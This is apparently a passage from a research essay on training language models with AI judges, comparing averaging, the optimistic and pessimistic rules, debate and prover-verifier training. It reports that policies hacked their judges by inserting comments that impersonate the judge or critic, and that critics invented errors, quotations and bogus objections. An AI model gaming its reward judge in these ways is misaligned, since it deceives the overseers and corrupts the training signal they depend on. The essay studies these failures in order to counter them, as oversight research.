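Averaging 32 answers offers little protection if the policy generated all of them. In the sucrose problem, the same answer of 0 earns nothing if one attempt in 32 gives it, but full marks if 20 do.

With a frozen judge, the policy can influence the rationales only through its response. Repeating a response never makes the judge more likely to accept it, so the policy can increase its reward only by finding a response that the judge already scores highly.

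Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. Before training, they replaced the true answers to some problems with the model's most common wrong answers and kept those labels fixed. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although the general-purpose Qwen models failed when the reward came from a live vote. The comparison is rough, because the remaining labels were true and the training sets differed in size. Still, a fixed target that was mostly wrong seems to have done less harm than one the policy could change.

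None of these experiments used a judge's rationales or took a maximum score, so they are weaker evidence about the optimistic rule than the experiments with AI judges. Freezing a judge also leaves its errors in place, and Wang's policies learned to exploit them with fluent wrong answers.

The protection is even weaker if the judge is a copy of the policy that updates with it, because training could then change the judge's rationales directly, even for a response that stays the same. As the share of favourable rationales grew, the score would rise at the same rate under the mean rule, but several times as fast under the optimistic rule while that share was small.

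## Training with an opponent who argues against the response

A judge may accept a wrong answer because nobody has pointed out the mistake. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems point out each other's mistakes in front of a judge. Each system is rewarded only for winning. A justification then helps a response only if the judge still finds it convincing after hearing the opponent's best reply.

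### A justification that has to survive a reply

Let z be an argument for response y, and let c be a reply to it. An advocate who can choose any argument and faces no opponent gets a score of

max over z of v(y, z).

This is the optimistic rule with an unlimited supply of rationales. In a debate with one argument and one reply, the score is

max over z of [min over c of v(y, z, c)].

In the line problem from *Generative Verifiers*, an advocate could defend the wrong intercept of −23/2 by arguing that the method is standard. An opponent could reply that −1 − 12 is −13, which the judge can check with one subtraction. The same reply defeats every argument for the wrong intercept, so the minimum is always 0.

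Unlike the optimistic rule, debate can work even when there are misleading arguments, as long as each one has a reply that defeats it. But correct answers are harder to defend in a debate, because at least one argument for a correct answer must withstand every possible reply, including dishonest ones. The main danger is therefore persuasive objections to correct answers, whereas under the optimistic rule it is persuasive defences of wrong ones.

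The pessimistic rule also keeps the lowest verdict, but its objections come from the judge's own rationales. The judge isn't rewarded for finding faults, so sampling more rationales only repeats the same search. During training, an opponent is rewarded more when its objections succeed, so it can get better at finding faults as the policy gets better at hiding them, but it can also get better at inventing faults.

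Irving and colleagues give an example of a question a limited judge could settle this way. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. The judge can't count them, but the debater must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. Repeating this about 30 times leaves a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

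More generally, they show that a judge who reads one argument can settle problems in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. If the debaters alternate over many moves and play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. They call this an analogy because it assumes ideal debaters and a judge that follows a fixed algorithm.

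*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models debate as a game in which one side's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other's is one minus that probability. If a suitable protocol exists for a question, the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff, even with limited computing power.

Real debates work this way only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They tested it with a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But a critic that writes text can make up its evidence, which neither program could do with pixels.

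### Debate compared with a lone advocate

The first large tests with language models compared debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer without an opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't see the stories, but the advocates could, and a tool marked which of the advocates' quotations were genuine. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

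| Judges' accuracy | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate under consultancy, because the selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

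The consultancy experiment is close to a test of the optimistic rule because it keeps the best of several one-sided justifications. However, the consultants were trying to persuade, whereas a judge writing its own rationales is supposed to be impartial.

Part of debate's advantage here came from information being hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in earlier experiments with people, many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks in which the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side, but on the tasks with nothing hidden, it didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

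These experiments measured how well judges chose between answers, not whether a policy learns to give better ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train the debaters, but they argued for assigned answers, so it couldn't test this either.

### Debate as a training reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a policy to solve competition maths problems, with debate setting the reward. The policy was a model in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

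Each debate had four steps:

1. The policy, acting as the generator, wrote a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acted as the critic and wrote a short critique of the solution.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The generator earned r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge voted eight times after reading only the solution, and the generator's reward was again the average vote. A third version rewarded the policy for matching the true answers, which the other two versions used only to measure progress.

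| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak really was higher, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

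The difference after the peak matters more. In the baseline, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, whereas under debate accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a policy that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it briefly.

The judge's performance also fell steadily in the baseline but held up much longer under debate. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance.

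In the baseline, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 30% of the way through training, 90% of its responses contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the generator didn't learn to impersonate the judge or the critic, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

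The hacked baseline already averaged eight verdicts on every response, so averaging was not enough to protect the judge. As with Rentschler and Roberts' panel, the responses that fooled this judge would have scored at least as well under the optimistic rule, which takes the maximum. Kenton and colleagues didn't train on the maximum, so we don't know how quickly a policy would have hacked it.

Adding an opponent wouldn't necessarily make it safe to use the maximum of the judge's votes as the reward. Suppose that after a good critique, only 20% of votes favour a wrong answer. The average reward is then 0.2, but if the votes are independent, the maximum of eight will give the answer full reward 83% of the time.

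To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Some of the delay in hacking may therefore reflect slower learning, which makes debate's advantage harder to measure. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much of the delay came from slower learning.

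Other ways of helping the judge did worse. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the policy hacked it faster than in the baseline. Asking the generator to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance fell quickly after the peak.

### Critics that hack the judge

Debate worked in these experiments only because the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

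A critic that always wins leaves the generator with little to learn from. Suppose the judge would normally accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a difference of 50 points. If an overly strong critic cuts both rates to a tenth, the difference falls to 5 points. The optimistic rule causes the same problem by accepting nearly everything.

Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, the critic will hack by default unless developers restrict it. Even the successful runs contained some hacking. The critic often pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic insisted that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

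Instructions to be honest didn't prevent this. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lowered its reward. A critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way.

The critic also has the advantage of moving second, because it can tailor its attack to the solution while the generator has to anticipate every attack. A word limit on the critic reduces that advantage but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

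Another possible remedy is to let the generator rebut the critic. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. The critic responded by bluffing, for example by making up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Allowing a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the ordinary judge, but the generator also started using capital letters and making accusations in its replies. A rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge.

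Some dishonesty from the critic may be acceptable as long as the generator's first response improves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that developers would deploy only that response, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue one side. In one test with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead the judge. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge performed worse, but the generator reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate with that judge.

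Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result from concurrent work by Wells and others, who trained a Qwen model on an easier set of maths problems. The generator became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues say the model could already solve most of these problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and others limited the length of its reasoning.

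A generator can keep learning from a misled judge if correct answers still win more often than wrong ones. Unusual correct answers are less likely to keep that advantage, because they give a critic more unfamiliar steps to attack. The optimistic rule is meant to protect these answers, but there are no separate results for them from either experiment.

### Does the opponent need training?

An opponent might help just by pointing out possible errors, without being trained to win. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested this on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, using best-of-N sampling instead of reinforcement learning. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

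The team could calculate the max–min formula directly from these scores. They simulated a stronger critic by choosing the most damaging of several critiques, and a stronger generator by choosing the solution with the highest score after criticism.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on average, either here or on the puzzles and proofs. The test could have missed a small benefit, because the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter.

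According to a follow-up comment on the work, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while keeping only the lowest score added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. An opponent's objections may therefore be most useful when several of them count toward the score and no single one decides it.

One of the team's examples shows why the most damaging critique can be unreliable. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point on a branching path. In the simplest case with two branches, the walker starts in the middle of a row of three points, and the program's formula gives 6 steps. One critique also arrived at 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

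Arcadia Alignment treats this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The walker needs one step to reach the first end and four more, on average, to reach the other. The judge correctly rejected the program, but it did so because of a false calculation. The same critique could have led it to reject a program that gave the correct answer of 5.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline in their preliminary runs. The two results may be compatible, since best-of-N only chooses among solutions the generator already writes, while training lets the generator learn which errors a fixed critic tends to miss. Neither team tested this explanation.

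### Training the judge on misleading solutions

A developer can also train the judge to resist wrong answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. For each problem, a large model, the prover, received either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. It earned the most for convincing a smaller verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role, and with wrong ones in the sneaky role.

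In each round of training, the researchers trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those from earlier provers, and then trained the prover against it. The sneaky prover was in effect searching for defensible wrong responses, which became training examples for the next verifier.

Later verifiers were harder to fool when the researchers attacked them with three kinds of newly trained sneaky provers. From the second round onwards, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The wrong solutions also became subtler, with fewer obvious mistakes and more isolated ones, such as mistranslating words into an equation.

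Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a similar model can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The helpful prover was also less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, although people working under a time limit found its solutions easier to check.

Debate gives the judge more information about each response without changing the judge itself, so if the critic misses an error, the judge is as easy to fool as before. Prover-verifier training makes the judge less likely to accept a whole class of wrong answers, so the judge needs no opponent afterwards. But the training requires correct answers to label the solutions, which debate can do without.

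Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles. They trained the prover only on the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to hack the verifier. A frozen judge doesn't get this kind of correction. It might also make the optimistic rule safer, though nobody has tested that combination.

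### When an opponent should beat the minimum

A simple model can show when an opponent is worth having. Suppose the critic always objects, and let

- f be the probability that it finds a real flaw in a wrong answer
- a be the probability that the judge upholds a real objection
- b be the probability that the judge upholds a bogus one.

The judge then rejects correct answers at rate b and wrong answers at rate fa + (1 − f)b. The difference between the two rates is

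f(a − b).

An opponent therefore helps only if it can find real flaws and the judge can tell real objections from bogus ones. The pessimistic rule depends on how often the judge detects a problem without help. The table compares the pessimistic rule, applied to eight independent readings, with a single vote after a critique. In every row, the judge wrongly objects to a correct answer in 2% of its own readings and upholds 80% of the critic's real objections.

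| Judge spots the flaw in one reading | Critic finds the flaw | Judge upholds a bogus objection | Difference under the pessimistic rule | Difference with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 79 points | 42 points |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 19 points | 42 points |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 19 points | 7 points |
| 5% | 60% | 70% | 19 points | 6 points |

If the judge notices the flaw fairly often, having it reread the answer works better than using an opponent and avoids the risk that the opponent manipulates the judge. Rereading helped in Huang and colleagues' pessimistic verification of proofs. An opponent works better when the flaw is hard for the judge to find but easy to check once pointed out, as with a numerical counterexample.

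*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar pattern on programming and logic problems. The study compared debate with consultancy, which has no critic, across five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. The critic could agree with a solution, so it didn't have to invent objections to correct ones. In three pairings, adding the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed roughly the same. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

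In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. For one of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, 67–82% of correct verdicts showed independent checking under consultancy, compared with 16–31% under debate. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, and the two conditions always appeared together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

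Even a skilled critic may struggle to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic on the true answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, so in the model's terms, a was harder to raise than f.

Training can also change which method works better. As a policy learns to avoid the errors its judge detects, the judge's chance of spotting a flaw falls, and rereading becomes less useful. If that chance drops to 2% in the table's example, the pessimistic rule rejects correct and wrong answers equally often. A critic that trains alongside the policy can keep searching for new errors, which may be why debate held up in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But the critic also learns which bogus objections the judge upholds, so b can rise too.

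Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate to set rewards, developers check that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge will verify the critic's claims. Training can change both, so a developer would need to repeat the check during training, using some problems with known answers.
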